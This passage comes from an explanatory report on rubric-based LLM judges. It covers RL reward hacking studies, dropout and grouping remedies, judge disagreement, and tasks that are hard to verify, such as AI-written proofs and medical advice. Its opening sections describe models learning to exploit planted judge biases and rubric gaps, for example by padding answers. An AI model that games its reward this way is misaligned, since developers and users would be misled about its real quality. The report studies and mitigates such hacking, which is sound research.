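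Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judge by adding a fixed bonus to its score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and its reward, which included the bonus, kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with one of the planted biases lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

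The model took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting a bias, so a check early in training could easily have found nothing wrong. It tended to start sooner when good answers often had the rewarded feature anyway. A planted bonus is probably cleaner and easier to exploit than most biases in a real judge.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Reward hacking is when a model learns to raise its reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it with real judges and distinguished two causes. A weak judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't. Or the rubric may omit something important, in which case even a perfect judge would reward worse answers.

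The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, so experts did not write them. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, graded answers to 300 test questions using the same rubrics.

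At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Medical runs | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Macro F1 against medical experts | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% throughout |
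| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| Final HealthBench score | 0.277 | 0.316 |

In science, the rejected share rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. When trained on medicine with the weak judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter model.

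Some of that rise could occur without any hacking. Once a model stops improving, it meets few new criteria, but the judge's random errors continue, so they account for a larger share of the new credits. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they don't depend on this measure. The model trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain over the untrained model by step 450, while the weak judge's scores were still rising.

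The row on medical experts is the most worrying for anyone choosing a judge. On answers from older GPT-4 models that the experts had graded, the weak judge's macro F1 was only about four points below the strong judge's, so a developer could reasonably have picked the cheaper weak judge. But the model trained with the weak judge got worse after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept most of its gains to the end. A developer therefore needs to recheck the judge during training, on the answers the model is writing at that point.

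The weak judge made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal shares. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, when the answer only implied a required claim, or when the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model improved. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

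### When the rubric leaves something out

The second cause remained even with a strong judge. The same three panel models compared answers to 500 medical questions from the original model and from the model trained on the strong judge's grades. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the ratings changed with training, both on these questions and in a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench.

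| Quality | Change on the 500 questions | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that required it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. HealthBench's physicians wrote more penalties. Together with criteria about correctness, these made up 22.5% of the weight, and the effect was much weaker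 there. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not retrain the model with more penalties.

Language models did the judging on both sides of the comparison. No physician read the two sets of answers, so it is unknown which set physicians would have preferred. The judges without the question's rubric had general instructions that amount to another rubric. They had to count false claims, rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, and give separate ratings for conciseness and relevance. The original rubrics hardly penalised padding, but these instructions did, so some disagreement was almost inevitable. Many patients would probably prefer the shorter answer, but a specialist might prefer the longer one. A few hundred blind comparisons by physicians could show which set they prefer.

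*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine with other models. Two judges compared a trained model with the original without using a rubric. One preferred the original in 66% of the cases it decided, and the other in 94%. But in writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so training on rubrics doesn't make answers worse in every field.

### Dropping criteria at random

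A model can exploit a criterion more easily if the reward includes it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tests leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward. The method draws a new selection at each step and scores all the answers in a group on the same criteria, so that their rewards remain comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one request, so the method needs no extra judge requests.

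The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade their answers on HealthBench Hard and on ResearchQA, a science test. The table shows the scores Claude gave, out of 100. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Model and test | Best score without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, about 30% dropped | Late score, about 50% dropped |
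|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than using dropout and continuing to train. The difference was at least ten points on the science test. Finding that point requires regular checks by a better judge, such as Claude. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but using it for a check every 20 steps is much cheaper than using it for the training itself. Dropout looks most useful for a team that can't tell when to stop.

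Dropping too many criteria also lowers scores. With about 60% of them gone, the largest model's medical score was 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, the other still rewards the same behavior. If each of two such criteria has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

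The medical gains may be no larger than the differences between training runs. The team ran almost every setting only once. It repeated only the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped, which scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

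*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the rubric's omissions. Points for lesser criteria can make up for a serious omission in an answer, so training can reward a model that can't reliably make the most important decision for collecting easier points instead.

The proposed remedy groups each checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five broad requirements. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the ear wax example, the eardrum warning and the symptoms that need a doctor might form a safety group worth 16 points, and an answer with only one of them would get none of those points. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the points if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

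The team measured appropriateness on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which it had kept out of training, and coverage on the criteria specific to each conversation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
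| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how a program combines the verdicts clearly matters. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics omit too much, could account for much of the rest. The two causes also work together, since extra material is worth adding only if it earns points and loses none.

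In medicine, the full remedy did no better than having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score, a simpler option that Gunjal and colleagues had already tested. In science, rewriting the groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

A language model forms the groups once, before training, and the training method stays the same. The team did not measure the burden the new rubrics place on the judge during training. A weak judge may also award too many points under these rubrics. One of the most common mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs was accepting an answer that met only part of a compound demand, and here that mistake would earn the answer all of the group's points.

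The team also fine-tuned the model on a published set of good answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and this result may matter more than the remedy. The model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and about the same on HealthBench as with the remedy. However, it lost about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests, of medicine and science. In medicine, rubrics seem to do less harm when developers use them to choose examples than when the model is trained to maximise its rubric score.

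The appropriateness scores also come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its macro F1 against HealthBench's physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. That test used ordinary answers, so the judge may be less reliable on the long answers that trained models write.

### Using judges' confidence and disagreement

The Berkeley team kept the same rubrics but changed how the judges supply the reward. Two judges read the whole rubric and rate each answer from 1 to 5. A judge that puts almost all its probability on a 4 counts for more than one that splits it between 2 and 5. If the two judges' ratings are more than 1.2 points apart, the program assigns the group's average reward, so the answer has no effect on the model.

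| Reward | HealthBench score (English) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Average of two judges | 0.307 |
| Two judges, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Two judges, weighted by confidence, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

The plain average used a different pair of judges from the last two rows, but it also fell short of the better judge in its pair. Ignoring the disputed answers raised the plain average's score from 0.307 to 0.347, and with that change both pairs beat every single judge. Because GPT-4o-mini was one of the training judges and also graded the test, the team had a model from another company regrade the answers. The combination of weighting and filtering still came first. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with known answers, the gain over the best single judge was 0.006 and not statistically significant.

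The HealthBench gain depends heavily on the threshold for disagreement. On half of the conversations, a limit of 1.2 points gave a score of 0.365, while a limit of 1.0 gave 0.235, which is worse than the untrained model. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that training runs vary a lot by chance, and the reported confidence intervals for HealthBench don't include that variation.

Using two judges was cheaper than using GPT-4o alone, at $4.46 per training run compared with $18.42, and produced a better model. Querying the judges one after the other increased the time needed to calculate the rewards from about one second per batch to two, though a developer could query them at the same time.

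In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model as the second judge, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than the DeepSeek model did. The filter therefore works largely by removing answers that a lenient judge overrates. But removed answers aren't penalized either, so if the stricter judge gave one a low rating for dangerous advice, the model doesn't learn to avoid that advice. It would be worth having a physician review a sample of the removed answers.

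## Tasks that expert rubrics cannot settle

Most of the faults described so far can be fixed, at least in principle. An expert can rewrite a bad criterion, a developer can pay for a better judge, and a larger panel can outvote one physician's mistake. For some tasks, these fixes don't help, or don't help yet, because the task itself is hard to grade.

### Degrees of verifiability

A task is verifiable to the extent that a procedure can check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion. Arithmetic is verifiable and a love poem isn't, but most expert work lies somewhere between.

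The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the work of producing an answer with the work of checking it. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some answers are much harder to check than to produce. Anyone can quickly propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them takes years.

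Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough test cases, a computer can check any solution in seconds. Sometimes preparation removes only part of the work. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but someone still has to look up a name that isn't on it.

A physician who writes a rubric does the medical thinking before the judge sees any answer. But a good answer may contain something the physician didn't list.

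Wei names five properties that make it easy to train a model on a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. A language-model judge with a rubric provides speed, scale and a ranking for almost any task, but it can't provide agreement on what is good or a close link between score and quality. Those depend on the task and on what experts know about it.

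### Four conditions

For a rubric score to mean what its users take it to mean, four things have to be true of the task.

- Experts can write the criteria beforehand. They write the rubric before they see the answers, so they have to foresee what a good answer contains.
- Experts can tell whether an answer meets a criterion. Otherwise nobody can check the judge's verdicts.
- Informed experts converge. The verdict should depend on the answer and not on who happens to sit on the panel.
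- Meeting the criteria tracks the result that matters. Patients want to get better, and a high score is useful to them only if it makes that more likely.

Courts also need to be able to tell whether a condition is met. In *What Info Is Verifiable?*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that people can insure against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because an insurance contract must be based on facts a court can establish.

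The ear-wax question meets all four conditions fairly well. Physicians know the usual advice, can see whether an answer gives it, and mostly agree on it. The person will also soon find out whether their ear is better. Medical uncertainty doesn't necessarily prevent a question from meeting the conditions, since genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on how often HealthBench's physicians disagreed. The four cases below are harder, and each mainly fails a different condition.

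### An original research idea

A rubric for original research cannot list everything a new idea must contain, because anyone who could write that list would already have had the idea. The rubric therefore has to leave out what matters most, or describe it so generally that the description gives the judge little help.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts grade work of this kind without a rubric tailored to the question. They took the central questions from two of other researchers' unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model is suited to. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, rented processors and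 access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that they couldn't tell what mattered.

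Some of these faults would have been easy to put on a checklist.

| Fault | Would a checklist have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit | Yes, a program can count pages |
| The persona paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15 | Yes |
| The papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the originals cited 52 and 69 | Partly, since a count doesn't show which missing works matter |
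| The agents relied on hand-picked or artificial data | Yes, if an expert had thought to write a criterion about it |
| One paper concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work | Only if the grader could see that the inference was too large |
| Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours | No, because this shows in the agents' logs and not in the papers |
| Neither paper made a contribution worth publishing | No |

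The conference would have rejected both papers without review just for exceeding the page limit. A checklist could have reached the right decision for a reason unrelated to the research. An agent can cut a page in minutes, and the paper would then pass that check with the same weak experiments.

In the same study, each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer during the work. The reviewer saw only the draft and the conference's review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults as the human experts. For example, both the AI reviewer and the experts described the traits studied in the persona paper as "hand-picked". But the AI reviewer listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally serious. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, then continued the work.

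This result does not show that the AI reviewer can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One of the outside reviewing tools that the agents used did recommend accepting early drafts.

The original authors could perhaps have written a detailed rubric from their own papers. Starace and colleagues did something similar for replications, where the published paper shows what a successful attempt should contain. For an open question, such a rubric would measure how closely the agent followed the original authors, and the agent would lose points for taking a better approach. The persona agent produced one result that might have interested the original authors but that nobody would have listed in a rubric in advance. Earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful answers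 in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already settled on their own way of answering the question, so they may have been harsher than usual. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into most of the same problems. More capable models have come out since, so the study is better evidence of how hard agents' research is to grade than of what agents can do now.

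Ordinary peer review isn't a reliable standard either. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Rubric grading requires experts to agree and to be able to write criteria beforehand, and both conditions are hard to meet for research.

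### A proof too long for its readers

On September 9, 2026, an OpenAI model finished a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose and runs to 1,147 pages. In a statement quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI says it held the proof back until October 16 because of its length and complexity, and that it finished a version a computer could check on that date. Five physicists who reviewed the work said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

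For those five weeks, few people, if any, could have graded the proof. The same is still true of other answers. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that many, but not all, had computer-checkable versions.

A rubric could grade a good deal of such a proof. Experts can usefully check, without following every step, that it states the theorem it claims to prove, uses the standard definitions and credits earlier work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, although the work passed the stronger tests the five physicists then wrote. It also reports that the work didn't properly credit the earlier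 research it was built on. Woit goes further in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* and argues that the result still falls short of what the official problem statement means by existence.

The rubric can't grade whether each step of the proof follows from the last. If the experts can't tell, their verdicts on that criterion will reflect something else, such as whether the proof uses respectable techniques and reads like the work of a competent mathematician. The experts might still agree with one another. A judge tested against those verdicts would look reliable, and a model trained on the judge's grades would learn to write proofs that look right.

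An average score is also a poor way to grade a proof. If one page of a 1,147-page proof contains an error, 99.9% of the pages are correct, but that error may invalidate the whole proof.

### A decision about the end of life

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with advanced dementia has severe pneumonia. Her son asks whether the doctors should put her on a ventilator or keep her comfortable and let the illness take its course.

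A rubric could require the answer to describe her chances accurately, explain what being on a ventilator is like, say that comfort care includes treatment for pain and breathlessness, and ask what she would have wanted. Physicians could probably agree on most of these criteria and on whether an answer met them.

Two physicians may disagree about the criterion "Recommends comfort care" even if neither has made a medical error. They could accept the same facts, including that a ventilator offers the patient a small chance of a few more months, and still differ on whether that chance is worth the discomfort.

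The rubric's author could avoid the dispute by giving points for setting out both options neutrally. That is often sensible, but it takes a side on whether the answer should recommend one. Some families want a recommendation from someone who has seen many such cases, and an answer that declines to give one may leave the son feeling abandoned. Choosing weights also involves a value judgment. Giving ten points for discussing survival and four for discussing comfort implies that survival matters more at the end of a life, even if the author chose the numbers in a hurry.

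### Advice whose effect takes years

Suppose a healthy 40-year-old asks what to eat to avoid a heart attack in old age. Physicians can write criteria for the answer, judge whether it meets them, and largely agree with one another. But an answer could meet every criterion and still recommend a diet that doesn't help the heart, or that does harm.

Graders can use the rubric to check whether the advice matches current guidelines, is safe alongside the person's medicines and states where the evidence is weak, but not whether following it will help. An answer recommending a practice that a trial later overturned, as in the medical reversals mentioned earlier, could have scored well at the time.

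Testing directly whether a model's health advice works is slow and expensive. Suppose a model recommends a diet that lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 10% to 9%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 13,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also take ten years, and by then nobody would still be using the model.

### Costly to check, or without a single right answer

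Each step of the proof either follows or doesn't, and the diet either prevents heart attacks or doesn't. Both are hard to check, but more specialists, more time or a longer trial would bring the experts closer to the truth. The ventilator case is different because the physicians could know everything about pneumonia and still disagree.

Enlarging a panel from three physicians to eleven cuts the majority's error rate on a factual question from about 4.6% to about 0.1%, if each physician is independently wrong 13% of the time, as in the earlier estimate. But suppose that 60% of physicians would choose comfort care for the woman with pneumonia and 40% would choose the ventilator. A majority of three would choose comfort care about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is much more repeatable, but it doesn't make the 40% any more mistaken.

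A tester can often tell which kind of disagreement they have by asking the experts what would change their minds. If a physician says a longer trial would, the criterion is hard to check. The present verdict is then provisional, and it may be worth paying for more expertise. If the physicians agree on every relevant fact and still give different verdicts, more expertise probably won't help. The tester could then accept either verdict, report how the panel split, or leave the criterion out of the score.

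Research ideas involve both kinds of disagreement. Experts may disagree about whether a surprising result is true, which is a factual question other researchers can test, and about whether it was worth six days of computing, which is partly a matter of taste. The second question may be easier to answer in ten years, once people have built on the result or forgotten it.

### When judges agree with one another but not with people

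*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, compares the two sorts of criteria using the same graders. It uses 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models had scored every answer for three qualities, which the paper calls rubrics.

The researchers class task quality as checkable, and linguistic acceptability and hallucination as subjective. Task quality is whether the answer does what the question requires, for example whether it lists the right documents for opening a bank account. Linguistic acceptability is whether the answer sounds natural to a native speaker, and the hallucination score records whether it contains unsupported claims. The table shows the average correlation between two graders' scores.

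| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another about as much as the people did (0.356 and 0.357), but a judge and a person agreed much less. From the judges' scores alone, a developer might have concluded that the judges could replace people.

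Agreement between judges shows how much they have in common, but not whether people care about it. The published correlations allow a rough estimate of that too. Suppose that each judge's score combines a view that all the judges share with an independent error of its own, and that the people's scores work the same way. Then:

overlap = (judge–person correlation)² ÷ (judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation)

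The overlap is 1 if the judges' shared view is the same as the people's, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It is about 0.70 for task quality, 0.45 for hallucinations and 0.34 for linguistic acceptability. On this estimate, the people didn't share about two thirds of what the judges had in common on linguistic acceptability.

When a question has a right answer, two graders who reason separately can agree because both have found it. Language models can also agree on questions without one, because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence on subjective criteria, where human graders also agree least and developers would most like reassurance.

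Averaging the judges' scores removes their separate errors but keeps the view they share. The researchers held out one of the three people at a time and used the average of the other two people's scores as the reference. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the reference was about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for the average of all five judges, and 0.43 for the held-out person. For task quality, the average of two judges correlated better with the reference than the held-out person did. For hallucinations, the five judges' average came close to the held-out person, at about 0.41 compared with 0.44.

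The hallucination result may reflect the effort of checking claims more than differences in taste. Whether a claim has support is usually a matter of fact, but someone may have to look it up, and the judges were told not to browse. A judge with a search engine might close much of that gap. The study also has only one checkable quality, so something else about task quality could explain the better result. The difference between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied widely by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

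Newer judges don't clearly solve the problem. On a second set of health questions, the correlation between GPT-5.5's scores and people's scores was only 0.12. But the released data don't show how well those people agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much of the weak correlation comes from the judge.

### Splitting the work into checkable parts

One health question came from a woman whose first child was born by Caesarean and who wanted a normal delivery for her second. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast an emphasis on a torn uterus and other dangers with the answer people wanted, which took her wish seriously, said that many such births go well, and then explained the risks in proportion. They picked this example and three others by hand, so it illustrates the gap but does not show how large it is.

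A defender of rubrics could reply that the problem is easy to fix. A physician can write the criteria "Says that many women deliver normally after a Caesarean" and "Mentions this before the risks", and a grader can check both. Most expert work consists of parts that someone can check, even when the whole seems to call for judgement. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* similarly notes that verification can happen at various levels of a problem, including its subproblems.

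Good evidence supports this reply. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, criteria that named specific facts made a small judge much more accurate. In Peng and colleagues' study, the best judge matched people on clear criteria. If the reply is right, the four hard cases are hard only because nobody has yet split them into fine enough criteria.

The reply applies best to the proof, because a proof already consists of steps. Checking it takes labour but doesn't require a choice between values. Mathematicians could divide the 1,147 pages among themselves and check them lemma by lemma. Someone would still have to check that the parts fit together, since a correct lemma can fail to establish what a later step needs. Checking that two versions of a proof match takes further work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team examined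 OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the computer-checked version didn't match the written paper.

Researchers can split the question of whether the diet reduces the risk of a heart attack into two steps. They can find out within months whether the diet lowers cholesterol, and they can use existing studies to estimate how much lowering cholesterol reduces the risk. This gives an earlier and cheaper answer than a trial lasting decades. But the diet could also do harm in a way unrelated to cholesterol, and a rubric made up of known steps has no criterion for an effect that nobody suspects, so researchers still need to see what happens to people on the diet.

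The AI reviewers of the research papers already commented separately on the data, the comparisons and the writing. They found many of the right faults but didn't identify which were fatal. A conference could add the criterion "Makes a contribution worth publishing" and give it most of the points, but deciding whether a paper meets it takes the same judgement as reviewing the paper without a rubric. Separating the judgements is still useful because it shows which one to send to an expert and which ones a model can handle.

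Splitting "best for the patient" into separate criteria does not settle the ventilator case. Physicians may agree on how each option affects the patient's length of life, comfort, dignity and earlier wishes, but to make a recommendation they must also decide how much each criterion counts, and they disagree about that. If length of life gets six points and comfort gets four, the ventilator may win, but swapping those points may reverse the result.

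Splitting a task into parts lets a rubric grade more of it, often much more, but the result can be misleading about the task as a whole. The checkable parts are the easiest to write criteria for, so they tend to take up most of the rubric. Developers who publish one score for a task that is only partly checkable should say which decisions the score leaves out.

The imbalance matters more in training. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. The same probably applies to the parts of a task. A research agent trained on a checklist would probably learn to write nine-page papers with enough figures and references long before it learned to choose a good question.

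## Other checks when experts cannot judge the answer

When experts can't settle whether an answer is good, a tester can look for evidence that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as patients' later health or the output of a program that checks proofs. A tester can also help the experts evaluate the answer, try out a judge on questions with hidden answers, or publish the experts' disagreement instead of resolving it.

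### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct test of an AI system's medical advice is to randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the system, then count how many patients in each group have bad outcomes. The tester has to define a bad outcome beforehand and recruit many patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. About half used a tool built on GPT-4o, which read their notes during the consultation, suggested changes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed.

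| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The raw failure rate was higher with the AI, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly over the clinics.

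Expert ratings improved much more clearly. In 2,000 consultations that physicians reviewed, the AI group had 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. The tool would have counted as a success on a benchmark based on those ratings.

This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but not a modest reduction. Its results also depended on what clinicians did with the advice, whereas a benchmark grades only the advice itself. In 1,000 consultations with a red alert, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5%, and the expert panel considered 71.6% of their decisions to follow or ignore it unjustified.

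Trials are also slow. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events could take over 100,000 patients. They enrolled patients from April to July 2025 and published in June 2026, and by then much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. The trial still needed expert opinion, because two physicians had to decide whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure. But judging what has happened to a patient is easier than predicting whether advice will work, and the physicians did not know which group each patient was in.

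*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites four recent studies that found a large gap between how models performed in evaluations and in use. It argues that even a well-designed benchmark cannot establish that its own score represents a real outcome. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, asks developers for evidence that scores correlate with clinical performance. However, it accepts agreement with experts as one form of that evidence, which does not help when experts cannot judge the answer.

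Forecasts can be easier to score than treatments. If a model gives a drug an 80% chance of passing its trial, the tester can wait for the result, count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and square the difference between that number and the forecast. The model scores 0.04 if the drug passes and 0.64 if it fails, and lower is better. The tester needs many forecasts, because even when 80% is the right forecast, the drug fails one time in five. The questions also need to have a clear answer by a known date.

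### Formal proofs and the 722 manuscripts

If someone writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. Running tests on code is similar, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, while a formal proof covers every case in the theorem.

Only some of the work in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 had been through this check. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. About 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some of the others could contain errors. The day after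 the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 more.

Seventeen of 722 is a small share, but few people could have read much of the collection in a day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real. It found mistakes in each of 11 manuscripts from the release. Liu helped build OSVerify. The mistakes could range from slips to fatal gaps, so the 11 results are not necessarily all false.

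Formalizing a proof largely removes the risk of a faulty step, but the formal theorem may not be the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had proved it when these manuscripts came out. If someone wrote it in Lean and accidentally required the number to be both even and odd, a proof would take only a few lines, because no such number exists. Lean would be correct to accept that proof, but it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

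In practice, a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem is harder to spot. The formal proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September was about 230,000 lines long, and mathematicians disputed whether its statement captured the intended problem. Liu also points out that the result concerned a fluid with an outside force acting on it, not the unforced problem.

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. In November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and released as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of that, but the hypothesis takes only a line or two to state. Other statements are harder to formalize correctly. Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered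 for its Yang–Mills proof was slightly too weak.

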